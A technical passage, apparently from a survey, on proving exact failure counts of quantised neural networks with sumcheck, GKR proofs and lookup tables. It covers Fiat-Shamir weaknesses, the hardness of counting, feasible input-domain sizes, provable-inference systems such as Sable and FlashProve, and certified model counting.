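Commitments to secret inputs also create a weakness in the Fiat-Shamir transformation. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that for any hash function used in a common kind of GKR-based argument, there is a circuit for which a prover can get a false statement accepted. The circuit depends on the hash function and can compute it, so the challenges are no longer independent of the calculation they test. Security proofs in the random oracle model do not rule out the attack, because a random oracle has no program that a circuit could contain.

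Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attack arguments in which the prover commits to a secret part of the input. The result of Jawale and colleagues covers calculations that the public input fully determines, such as counting for a public circuit, so the two results do not conflict.

Cryptographers disagree about how worrying the attack is. Matthew Green argues in the blog post *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that idealised models can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in reality. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the attack exciting in theory but expects no practical break. He notes that researchers have published dozens of papers on failures of the transformation since 1986, and that even the new examples are highly contrived. Arnon and Yogev are working on a modified transformation that would remain secure when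 attackers can see the hash function's program (*Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, 2025).

For certificates of exact counts, it matters who designs the circuit. A prover that chooses both the circuit and its secret inputs could in principle attack the proof by building the hash function into the circuit. This attack does not apply if an independent party writes the circuit and can see that it does not contain the hash function. Even then, there is no general proof that the argument is sound with an ordinary hash function.

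### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Those standards are meant to resist quantum computers.

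The best public clue to the algorithms comes from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who says that his company received a briefing. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his advice to assume that the problem concerns anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. RSA is an encryption and signature method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. If Prince's advice describes the weaknesses correctly, they would affect the different kinds of certificate as follows:

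| Certificate | Basis of its soundness | Effect of a break of RSA and elliptic curves |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive sumcheck | The verifier's coins | None |
| Williams's written proof | The reader's coins | None |
| Sumcheck with hashed challenges | The hash function | None directly |
| The same with hash-based commitments | The hash function | None directly |
| The same with elliptic-curve commitments | The hash function and discrete logarithms | A prover could change committed values and prove false counts |

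Interactive sumcheck does not need a secure connection, because its soundness bound covers every prover, including an attacker who intercepts and replaces messages. The verifier only has to start with the right circuit and keep its later challenges unpredictable.

The weak algorithms are probably not the standard hash functions, such as SHA-2 and SHA-3. Anthropic and OpenAI say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and one of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, depends on the security of such hash functions. This reasoning does not extend to hash functions outside those standards, such as Poseidon2, which the *VRMaaS* prototype uses.

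A fast way to compute discrete logarithms would remove the basis of the proof by Kalai and colleagues in the affected groups, whereas the result by Jawale and colleagues rests on LWE, an assumption about lattices. In November 2026 Anthropic had shared separate findings on lattices, which the companies say are unrelated to the new weaknesses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports a new quantum attack on some lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. For practical sizes, the attack is far slower than the best earlier ones. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure, the type behind ordinary LWE, and CIRG considers this evidence for the security of such lattices.

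Breaking a commitment scheme would also make old proofs that rely on it less trustworthy. Someone who checks an archived proof years later cannot tell from the proof itself whether the prover made it before or after learning to forge commitments. A trustworthy timestamp could settle this, but only if it does not depend on the broken cryptography. A verifier that ran the interactive protocol with its own random coins can still rely on the result. Williams's proof also remains as reliable as when it was written, because each new reader picks a new random t.

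## How is a neural network's failure rate turned into a count?

The protocols above work for any circuit that the prover and the verifier agree on. To certify how often a neural network is wrong, the two parties use a failure circuit, which outputs 1 exactly when its input leads the network to give an answer that violates the network's specification. The failure rate is the number of inputs on which this circuit outputs 1, divided by the number of possible inputs.

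A failure circuit combines a quantised network with a specification. In a quantised network, the weights and activations (the numbers that neurons pass on) are integers of a few bits, so ordinary gates can compute the network's answer. The specification is a second circuit that computes the right answer from the same input. A few more gates compare the two answers and output 1 if they differ.

### A network with four input bits

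Suppose a network is a single neuron that outputs 1 if 2x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 is at least 3. It should output 1 exactly when at least three of its four input bits are 1, so the weight of 2 is a flaw.

If x1 = 0, the network outputs 1 only when the other three bits are all 1, which is correct. If x1 = 1, one further 1 is enough for the network, but the specification asks for two. The network is therefore wrong when x1 = 1 and exactly one of the other bits is 1. This happens on 1100, 1010 and 1001, so the failure rate is 3/16. The failure polynomial is

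g = x1·[x2(1 − x3)(1 − x4) + (1 − x2)x3(1 − x4) + (1 − x2)(1 − x3)x4].

When x1 is replaced by the variable X, three of the eight settings of the other bits contribute X and the rest contribute 0, so the first round polynomial is 3X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 0 and 3, which add up to the claimed count. If the challenge is 7, the next polynomial is 14 − 7X. Its values at 0 and 1 must add up to 21, the value of 3X at X = 7, and they do.

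This short polynomial comes from finding the failures by hand, which nobody can do for a larger network. In general, the parties translate the network and the specification separately into polynomials N and T and combine them with the parity rule, N + T − 2NT. Counting the inputs on which each one outputs 1 would not be enough, because two circuits that each output 1 on half the inputs could agree on every input or on none. In the example, the network outputs 1 on eight inputs and the specification on five, and the difference equals the number of failures only because every failure is a false alarm.

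### Which answers are wrong?

The specification must define which outputs are correct for every input in the domain, and the verifier must be able to evaluate the specification's polynomial at a random point. A set of labelled examples does not meet these conditions. The MNIST collection, for example, contains 70,000 labelled images of handwritten digits, but there are 2^100 black-and-white images of even 10 × 10 pixels. Most of these show no digit, and no known formula gives the right answer for the rest. A circuit could store the labels of a test set, but the domain would then contain only the test set, and the verifier could run the network on it directly.

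Some useful properties are easy to compute on every input. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, the paper that introduced NPAQ, define several:

- **Robustness.** An image counts as a failure if it differs from a given image in at most k pixels and the network assigns it to a different class.
- **Trojans.** Someone may have trained the network to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern of pixels appears. The count covers the images with this pattern that get the chosen answer.
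- **Fairness.** Two copies of the network receive the same personal data except for one feature, such as gender, and the circuit compares their predictions.
- **Agreement.** Two different networks receive the same input, and the count covers the inputs on which their answers differ.

Specifications for control systems can also be simple rules. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of its standard test properties requires that "clear of conflict" never get the highest score when an intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft itself. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, note that 34 of the 45 networks violate this property for at least one input. Unlike a yes-or-no check, a count of the violating inputs can rank those 34 networks.

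The specification must also exclude bit strings that don't represent a valid input. In the census data that Baluta and colleagues use, a feature with five categories takes three bits, which leaves three unused codes. The failure circuit must output 0 on any string containing one of these codes, and the failure rate is the count divided by the number of valid inputs.

### Turning neurons into gates

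Binarised networks are the easiest to translate. They often contain batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each neuron's sum by real numbers, but these numbers disappear in the translation. In an example from Baluta and colleagues, a neuron outputs 1 if (x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 + 0.37) · 0.8 + 2 is at least 0, where each x is 1 or −1. If the inputs are recoded as 0 and 1, the condition becomes that their sum is at least 1.065. The sum is an integer, so the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two inputs are 1.

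With more bits per number, the circuit also needs multiplications and an activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with 0 and leaves other sums unchanged. An example is a network with five 4-bit inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output neuron, with integer weights from −7 to 7. Each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a fixed offset, applies ReLU and drops the last six bits, which leaves a 4-bit activation. The output neuron tests whether its weighted sum reaches a threshold. The domain contains all 2^20 combinations of input values.

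A circuit can multiply by a fixed weight with shifts and additions. For example, 5a is 4a + a and 7a is 8a − a, and no weight in this range takes more than two additions or subtractions. A full adder, which adds three bits, takes five gates if parity counts as one gate. The hidden sums fit into 11 bits, so each addition takes 55 gates, and the hidden layer needs at most 160 additions, or 8,800 gates. The output neuron needs at most 32 additions of 12 bits, or 1,920 gates. ReLU needs far fewer gates, 80 for all 16 neurons, because it only sets the four remaining bits to 0 if the sum is negative. The final comparison takes one gate, since the threshold can be included in the offset so that the sign bit gives the result.

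The subtractions add about 80 gates, bringing the network to at most 10,900 gates, or about 8,000 if the weights are evenly spread over their range. The specification requires additional gates. Adders use many gate outputs more than once, so the circuit needs the Tseitin encoding or another method for handling reused gates.

Multiplying two activations by each other, as language models do, is more expensive. For two 8-bit numbers it takes about 340 gates.

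### Letting the field do the arithmetic

Sumcheck already works with numbers modulo p, where a weighted sum is a polynomial of degree 1, so the additions that take up nearly all of the Boolean circuit need no gates. But ReLU and comparisons depend on whether a number is negative, and no polynomial of low degree can test this.

One solution is to split each sum z into bits. For a hidden neuron in the example, the bits satisfy

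z + 1024 = s0 + 2s1 + 4s2 + ... + 1024s10.

The last bit, s10, is 1 exactly when z is at least 0, and the activation is s10(s6 + 2s7 + 4s8 + 8s9). The whole network needs 188 such bits per input instead of 10,900 gates.

However, these bits are harder to fit into a plain sumcheck than gate variables. In the Tseitin encoding, the factor that enforces an equation between two bits has degree 2, but the factor for an equation between 11-bit numbers would have a degree in the thousands. The prover can instead commit to the bits for all 2^20 inputs, about 200 million in total, and then prove that the equations hold. If E(y) is the difference between the two sides of an equation on input y, the verifier picks a random point u, and the prover uses sumcheck to show that eq(u, y)·E(y) adds up to 0 over all y. If the equation fails on even one input, this sum is nonzero except with probability at most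 20/p. The same test, applied to s² − s, shows that every committed value s is 0 or 1. A last sumcheck adds up the failure bits.

The other solution is a lookup table that lists every possible sum next to its activation. In the example, the hidden neurons share a table of 2,048 rows and the output neuron has one of 4,096 rows, so each input requires 17 lookups. The prover commits to the activations and to the number of times mt that it uses each row t. A random coefficient combines each pair of sum and activation into a single number. The verifier then picks a random α, and the parties check that

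Σ 1/(α − f) = Σ mt/(α − t),

where f runs over all the pairs that the prover used and t over the rows of the table. If some pair is not in the table, its term on the left has no counterpart on the right, and the two sides differ for almost every α. The prime must exceed the number of lookups, about 18 million, because p copies of the same false term would add up to 0.

| Operation | Boolean gates | Field arithmetic with bits | Field arithmetic with tables |
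|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | about 10,800 gates | no gates | no gates |
| ReLU | 80 gates | 176 bits | 16 lookups |
| Comparison with the threshold | 1 gate | 12 bits | 1 lookup |
| Needs a secure commitment | no | yes | yes |

A table works equally well for any activation function or rounding rule, but its size doubles with each additional bit in the sum, so a 32-bit sum would need more than four billion rows. Boolean gates produce the largest encoding, but they preserve soundness against a prover with unlimited computing power.

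Encodings designed for satisfiability solvers can give the wrong total in sumcheck. Baluta and colleagues illustrate the problem with the condition x1 + x3 ≥ 2. A small circuit sorts the two bits into y1 and y2, with the larger first, and the formula requires y2 to be 1. Only one input meets the condition, but the compact encoding leaves y1 free, so the formula has two satisfying assignments. NPAQ avoids the error by counting only distinct inputs. Sumcheck counts every satisfying assignment, so it needs an encoding in which the inputs determine all the other variables.

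### Counting failures is as hard as counting solutions

Even deciding whether a network has any failures is difficult. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that this problem is NP-complete for quantised networks of fixed precision, as it is for networks with exact rational numbers. This holds for specifications made of linear inequalities and for those that refer to individual bits. The paper also corrects a common reading of a 2021 result that seemed to show quantisation makes verification harder, perhaps as hard as any problem in PSPACE. That result relied on the richer bit-level specifications and applies when the number format is a separate part of the problem.

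Small networks can express #SAT. The clause (x1 OR NOT x2 OR x3) corresponds to a neuron that outputs 1 if x1 − x2 + x3 is at least 0. One more neuron tests whether all the clause neurons output 1. If the specification treats every output of 1 as wrong, the failures are exactly the formula's satisfying assignments. Baluta and colleagues prove by a reduction of this kind that counting is #P-hard even for binarised networks, and Marzari and colleagues prove that it is #P-complete for general networks with a finite set of inputs.

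Translating clauses into neurons adds no inputs, so #SETH also rules out a prover that handles every network with n input bits in 1.99^n steps times a fixed power of the network's size.

Approximating the count is also hard if the error must be small relative to the count. Baluta and colleagues point out that an efficient randomised method for doing so would give every problem in NP an efficient randomised algorithm.

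### What counting programs have achieved

Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 84 binarised networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. It finished 1,025 of 1,056 counting problems within the limit of 24 hours per problem. The formulas had up to about 3.5 million variables, and the domains had 2^96 inputs for the trojan problems and 2^66 for the fairness problems. The resulting counts are estimates with a nominal error factor of 1.8, the same as in the comparison with exact BDD counts.

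The robustness results show why counts are useful alongside test accuracy. A network with 88% accuracy misclassified 13% of the images within two pixels of a test image, while one with 76% accuracy misclassified 11%.

For these robustness problems, however, exhaustive search would have worked better. The largest region contained about 75 million images. At a billion operations per second, running even the largest network on all of them would take roughly an hour and give the exact count. NPAQ failed to finish 17 of 30 such problems in 24 hours.

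Marzari and colleagues count failures exactly by splitting the domain into boxes. They use an ordinary verification program to check whether each box contains a failure and whether it contains a correct answer. If it contains both, they cut it in half and check each half, continuing until every box contains only correct answers or only failures. They then add up the sizes of the boxes that contain only failures to get the count. In their example with two inputs, 8,951 of the 10,201 grid points are failures, or 87.7%.

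The method soon becomes too slow. It took between 196 and 234 minutes on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and had not finished after 24 hours on networks with five or ten inputs or on the ACAS Xu networks. Exhaustive search is again faster on a coarse grid. With three decimal digits per input, a two-input domain has about a million points, which a network this small can process in seconds. Splitting the domain into boxes makes more sense for very fine grids or continuous inputs.

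Marzari and colleagues also give a faster randomised method that returns an interval. After four hours on one ACAS Xu network, it showed with at least 99% confidence that between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs violate the property. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) obtains intervals without this statistical uncertainty. It divides the inputs into regions that are provably safe, provably unsafe or undecided. The safe regions give a lower bound on the probability of a safe answer, and the unsafe ones give an upper bound.

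Exact counting remains difficult even for binarised networks. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of several counters on 960 robustness problems, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. Of the exact counters, Ganak solved 424 problems and PBCount solved none. Yang and colleagues' own program, which works with neurons directly instead of translating them into clauses, produced certified results for 827, but these are again estimates within a factor of 1.8, with 80% confidence. They suggest quantised networks with more bits for future work.

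### From the circuit to the program in use

An accepted proof establishes the count for the failure circuit. The count applies to a deployed program only if that program gives the same answers as the network in the circuit. In the four-bit example, a program that tests for "more than 3" instead of "at least 3" is wrong only on 0111, so the number of failures falls from three to one.

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example in double precision, where 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes out as 0 but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes out as 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues prove that guarantees about a network computed in exact real arithmetic need not hold for the deployed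 version.

Rounding can also break basic properties of an activation function. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic its value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger number. Checking the program code itself is not yet a practical alternative. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, and on average the tools gave correct verdicts in 11% of cases and incorrect ones in 3%.

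Quantised networks avoid most of these problems, as *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) points out, because integer addition gives the same result in any order. Order still matters if the program caps sums at a maximum. With a cap of 7, (7 + 1) − 1 is 6 but 7 + (1 − 1) is 7. The circuit must therefore copy the program's rules for overflow, rounding and ties between classes. The count applies only to the quantised network, since the original may fail on different inputs.

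A verifier with access to the deployed program can compare it with the circuit on random inputs. If the two agree on 1,000 inputs, the verifier can be 99% confident that they differ on less than about 0.5% of the domain. But the circuit's certified failure rate then holds for the program only to within about half a percentage point.

The specification can also be wrong. If the designers of the four-bit network wanted x1 to count double, the network is right on all 16 inputs, and the three certified failures are errors in the specification. Robustness specifications assume that changing a few pixels never changes the right answer. That is plausible for two pixels out of 100, but less so for five, which may be enough to turn one digit into another.

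A plain count weights every input equally, but in use some inputs may occur much more often than others. The four-bit network's failure rate in use can range from 0, if x1 is always 0, to 1, if the only inputs are 1100, 1010 and 1001. Weighted sums can correct for this, but only if the parties can write down the actual distribution of inputs.

The trojan experiments by Baluta and colleagues show how much a real network's rate on test images can differ from its rate on all possible images. One network gave the attacker's chosen answer on 78% of test images with the trigger pattern, but on only about 0.2% of all possible images with that pattern. Another network gave the attacker's chosen answer on 12% of such test images and 25% of all possible images with the pattern.

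## How small must the network's input domain be?

Running a circuit with S gates on all 2^n inputs takes about S · 2^n operations, and a sumcheck prover performs some multiple of that number. The best recent systems take roughly 50 to 100 times as long to prove a network's calculation as to run it. Whether anyone can certify an exact failure rate therefore depends mainly on the size of the input domain.

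### Four domains

A network that adds two numbers modulo 113, a common test case in interpretability research, has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 64^4 = 2^24 inputs, or about 16.8 million. An ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft. At 8 bits per measurement, it has 2^40 inputs, or about 1.1 trillion. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the MNIST digits, there are 2^784 possible inputs, or about 10^236.

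The table assumes a circuit with 100 layers of 10,000 gates, a machine that performs a billion gate operations per second, and a prover that takes 50 times as long as plain evaluation. The memory columns show the space needed to store one layer's values on all inputs.

| Domain | Inputs | Plain evaluation | Prover | One layer, as bits | One layer, as 8-byte numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 12,769 | 13 seconds | 14 minutes | 20 MB | 1.3 GB |
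| Four tokens | 2^24 | 4.7 hours | 10 days | 21 GB | 1.3 TB |
| Aircraft control | 2^40 | 35 years | 1,700 years | 1,400 TB | 88,000 TB |
| Binary images | 2^784 | 3 × 10^225 years | over 10^227 years | impossible | impossible |

The prover's figures for the first domain are for 2^14 = 16,384 bit strings, because two numbers below 113 take seven bits each.

At these speeds, one machine can prove a count over about 12 million inputs in a week, slightly fewer than the four-token domain contains. A thousand machines can cover about 12 billion inputs, or between 33 and 34 input bits.

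Enumeration is feasible for the first two domains. Gross and colleagues carried it out for 151 transformers, using about 2^47 floating-point operations for each. A GPU that performs ten trillion operations per second would need 14 seconds per network. On average, a transformer was correct on 99.92% of the 16.8 million inputs and failed on about 13,000. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because longer ones would have made enumeration infeasible. A fifth number would multiply the size of the domain by 64.

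For images, the only option is to choose a smaller domain. There are 307,721 images that differ from a given 28-by-28 image in at most two pixels, about 80 million that differ in at most three, and about 16 billion that differ in at most four. Under the table's assumptions, the prover would need about four hours for two pixels, 46 days for three, and 25 years for four.

### Proofs of a single answer

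Nearly all proof systems for neural networks address a different problem, in which a customer sends an input to a company's server and wants to know that the promised network produced the answer.

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) was an early system of this kind, an interactive proof for networks with three or four layers. It covered only networks made of additions and multiplications, which excludes ReLU, but these networks still recognised 99.4% of MNIST digits correctly. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) extended the approach to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and kept the weights secret. *zkLLM* (2024) applied sumcheck and lookup tables to language models with up to 13 billion parameters.

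The table shows how far proving times have fallen since then. A token is a word or part of a word.

| System | Parameters | Calculation | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | A100 GPU | 803 s |
| zkGPT (2025) | 124 million | one inference | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s |
| *Sable* (2026) | 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, 16 billion per token | 24 × 1,024 tokens | H100 GPU | 223 s |

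*Sable* takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM. Part of the gain comes from newer hardware, and zkLLM also hides the weights, which *Sable* does not. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the weights as well. It uses error-correcting codes and hash-based commitments, and by default each proof checks only one output token.

The overhead depends on what the proving time is compared with. *Sable* takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own program for running the same integer version of the 32.5-billion-parameter model, but about 90 times as long as a standard 8-bit program. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a standard program needs to process the prompt. Proving adds more overhead to training than to inference. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that takes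 two to four minutes to prove one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

These provers save memory by processing the network one layer at a time. For 4,096 tokens, *Sable* commits to about 10^11 numbers but uses only 37 GiB of GPU memory and 101 GiB of ordinary memory, because it recomputes intermediate values instead of storing them.

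The verifier's work varies widely. In *Sable*, the proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Most of that time is spent running slow Python code, so a better implementation might take a few seconds. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) report in *zkAgent* that a proof of a coding assistant's complete run took 100 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to check.

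In *Sable*, the integer version and the original model disagree on the most likely next token at 13.7% of positions in a standard text collection, so a failure count certified for the integer version could differ substantially from the original model's count.

### From one answer to a count

Some systems prove a network's accuracy on a test set, which is a count over a list of inputs. zkCNN can do this for a network with secret weights. *pvCNN* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2022) covers the case where several outside testers supply test data they don't want to publish.

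If the network's owner knows the test inputs in advance, they can tune the network to them before committing to its weights. In an audit described by Xia and colleagues, the auditor prevents this by choosing the inputs after the commitment. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations on 512 tokens took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. A count over the whole domain also avoids the tuning problem, because it leaves no untested inputs on which the network could do worse.

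A proof can also cover a whole region of inputs without counting them. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, prove that no small change to a given input alters a secret network's answer. Their system, PANDA, bounds each neuron's value from above and below with two linear functions that hold throughout the region, so it doesn't have to go through the inputs one by one. The prover searches for good bounds outside the proof, and the proof only shows that they are valid. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, this took five minutes, and checking the proof took ten seconds.

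In effect, PANDA certifies a failure count of zero. If the network fails anywhere in the region, or if the bounds are too loose, the method proves nothing and does not show how many failures there are.

No one seems to have demonstrated a proved count of failures over a network's entire domain. None of the systems above provides one, and Xia and colleagues sort the field into inference, training, and audits of training, with no class for such counts. But the components exist, since a prover can treat the whole domain as one large batch of inputs and add up the failure bits with one more sumcheck.

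Proving each answer separately would be far too slow. The company Polyhedra says it takes about 2.2 seconds to prove one inference of VGG-16, an image classifier with 15 million parameters. At that rate, 2^24 proofs would take about 14 months. The verifier would also have to check every proof, which could easily take longer than running the network on every input.

Checking random samples of the calculation takes less computation but does not give an exact count. Song's system proves only a random selection of a model's computation blocks. With the default settings, a company could skip almost half the work on every response and still pass. The system needs 105 samples per group to detect cheating on half the work and 691 to detect cheating on a tenth. If each block were the network's calculation on one input, finding a single wrong result among 2^24 with the same confidence would take about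 1.2 billion samples, or 73 times the number of inputs.

### A million gates and 2^24 inputs

The circuit from the first table has a million gates in 100 layers. Over a domain of 2^24 inputs, plain evaluation at a billion gates per second takes 16,777 seconds, or 4.7 hours. The prover needs 8 to 10 days with the overhead of *Sable*, and 14 to 18 days with that of FlashProve.

If the two parties use the GKR protocol on 2^24 copies of the circuit, the conversation has 5,324 rounds, and the prover sends about 156 kilobytes. The verifier goes through the million gates once to evaluate the wiring polynomials, then does a few thousand more steps for the round checks. This takes a few hundredths of a second and is several hundred thousand times less work than plain evaluation. With a prime near 2^61, a false count passes with probability about 1 in 160 trillion.

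However, this comparison greatly overstates how long plain evaluation takes. A 64-bit processor can apply a logic gate to 64 inputs at once by storing one input's value in each bit of a machine word. If it performs a billion such operations per second, plain evaluation takes 4.4 minutes instead of 4.7 hours. The prover can compute the gate values the same way, but after the first challenge it has to work with full-sized field elements.

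The saving is even larger if the computer runs the network directly in integer arithmetic. One network of about this size has six 4-bit inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons and one output neuron. Its 8,640 weights range from −7 to 7, and one run takes about 17,000 multiplications and additions. At 100 billion small-integer operations per second, one processor core can run it on all 2^24 inputs in three seconds.

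The measured overheads compare proving with this kind of direct calculation, not with evaluating logic gates one at a time. Multiplying 4.7 hours by 50 therefore overestimates the proving time for a prover that does the arithmetic directly in the field. With one table lookup per neuron, the network needs 193 lookups per input, or 3.2 billion across all inputs. *Sable* made 108 billion lookups in its 92.5-second proof, so at the same rate, this proof would take about three seconds on a GPU. The committed values would take up 13 GB at four bytes each. A GPU that performs ten trillion operations per second could run the network on all inputs in about 0.03 seconds, so proving would take about 100 times as long as running the network, close to the measured overheads.

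This estimate leaves out the specification, which needs its own lookups, and some fixed overhead. In *Sable*, even the smallest sumcheck round takes 12 to 18 microseconds, and a proof has thousands of rounds. The prover also has to split the lookups into groups smaller than the prime. *Sable* uses a prime just below 2^31 and limits each group to 2^30 lookups, so this network would need four groups. Even if the proof took ten times as long as estimated, it would take half a minute instead of 10 days.

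The faster proof needs a secure commitment, and checking it would save little time because running the network on all inputs takes only three seconds on one core.

### The aircraft domain again

The same approach makes the aircraft domain feasible. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 weights, so one run takes about 26,000 operations. Running it on all 2^40 inputs takes 2.9 × 10^16 operations, which would take 48 minutes on a GPU at ten trillion operations per second, or 3.3 days on a processor core at 100 billion operations per second. The 35 years in the table come from a larger calculation on a much slower machine.

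A proof would need about 305 lookups per input, one for each hidden neuron and each of the five outputs. The prime in *Sable* is too small for a count of up to 2^40, but the parties can split the domain into 1,024 parts of 2^30 inputs, certify the count for each part and add the results. Each part needs about 330 billion lookups. *Sable* reports a proof for four sequences of 4,096 tokens, with 431 billion lookups, that took 253 seconds. At that rate, all 1,024 proofs would take a little over two days on one GPU.

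The four-sequence proof was 239 MiB long and took 27 seconds to check. If all 1,024 proofs were similar, they would fill about 260 GB, and one processor core would need 7.6 hours to check them. That is about ten times as fast as using the same core to run the network on every input. But a verifier could use a GPU to run the network on every input in less than an hour.

At 10 bits per measurement instead of 8, the domain would have 2^50 inputs and proving would take about six years on one GPU. Proving time also grows in proportion to the number of neurons. For networks with a few hundred neurons, 2^40 inputs is therefore close to the limit for a single GPU, and a thousand GPUs would raise the limit to about 2^50.

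### When the verifier could simply run the network

A proof doesn't make larger domains feasible, because the prover must first find the count. It only moves the work from the verifier to the prover, who does 50 to 100 times as much as the verifier would have.

A verifier that has the weights and enough computing power should run the network on every input. The result is just as exact, with no soundness error and no cryptographic assumptions. Unlike a certified count, it also shows which inputs fail. This takes seconds on a GPU for the networks of Gross and colleagues.

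The proof is useful if the verifier is much weaker than the prover, for example if a small device has to check a certificate before it accepts a new network. With the GKR protocol, the device needs only enough time to read the circuit once, so it can check a count that takes hours or days to find and that it could not compute itself.

A proof can also save work overall if many parties want to check the same count. If proving takes 50 times as long as enumeration and checking takes almost no time, the proof saves work once more than 50 parties would otherwise do the enumeration themselves, or more than 90 if proving takes 90 times as long. The proof must be non-interactive, because otherwise the prover would have to repeat its part for every verifier.

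The case for a proof is strongest when the network's weights are secret, because the verifier then cannot rerun the network, however fast its computer is. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives a similar reason for FlashProve, which is that users of a commercial model cannot check that the answers come from the model they were promised. Song points out that these users lack the weights, the hidden instructions and the random numbers that the company's server uses.

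Zhong and colleagues give the example of a hospital that has trained a network to predict patients' risk from their symptoms. The hospital cannot publish the weights because they may reveal information about the patients in the training data. If the network took the answers to 24 yes-or-no questions as input, its domain would have 2^24 inputs, which the hospital could enumerate in seconds.

With a proof, the regulator learns only the count, and the commitment ties that count to one set of weights. The regulator could instead ask the hospital to run the network on all these inputs and hand over the answers without showing the weights. But the regulator would then have a complete copy of the network's behaviour, and the hospital could have produced the answers with a different network.

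For this purpose, the proof system has to hide the weights. *Sable* reveals a little about them in every proof, so about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights for up to 688,127 batches of proofs. A single certified count would use only a tiny part of that allowance, but the hospital would need a new commitment and a new proof each time it retrained the network.

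## How does sumcheck compare with other certificates for a count?

Model counters, programs that count a formula's satisfying assignments, can support their results with written proofs. They usually compile the formula into an equivalent circuit whose satisfying assignments are easy to count, then prove that the formula and the circuit agree on every input. Checking such a proof requires no randomness, so a false count cannot pass by chance. However, the proof can be extremely long.

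### Compiling the formula

The inputs of each AND gate in the circuit must depend on different variables, so that we can multiply their probabilities. The two inputs of an OR gate must never both be 1, so that we can add their probabilities. Randal Bryant, Wojciech Nawrocki, Jeremy Avigad and Marijn Heule call such a circuit a partitioned-operation graph (POG) in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*.

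The running example, (x1 AND x2) OR x3, breaks the second rule, because x1 AND x2 can be 1 at the same time as x3. An equivalent circuit that follows both rules is

x3 OR (NOT x3 AND x1 AND x2).

With fair bits, x3 is 1 with probability 1/2 and the AND gate is 1 with probability 1/8. The sum is 5/8, so the count is 5.

The same circuit gives the output probability for other distributions of independent bits. If x3 is 1 with probability 3/4, the result is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16, as before. Sumcheck would need a new run for each distribution. We can also evaluate the circuit at field elements. At the point (7, 10, 4) modulo 101, the POG gives 4 − 3 · 70 = −206, or 97, which is the value from the honest run. Bryant and colleagues suggest comparing the outputs of two compilers by evaluating them at random field elements, since circuits for different functions will probably give different values.

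Every binary decision diagram can be rewritten as a POG, because a node that tests x is the OR of "x AND one branch" and "NOT x AND the other branch". A POG can be much smaller than a diagram, since its AND gates can separate parts of a formula that share no variables.

### Proving that formula and circuit agree

The proof format of Bryant and colleagues is CPOG, for "certified POG". It starts from a formula made of clauses, which for the running example is (x1 OR x3) AND (x2 OR x3). Let a stand for the gate NOT x3 AND x1 AND x2, and b for the output x3 OR a. The certificate then has three parts:

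1. **The gates.** The certificate defines a and b and shows that the OR gate follows its rule. Since a requires NOT x3, a and x3 cannot both be 1.
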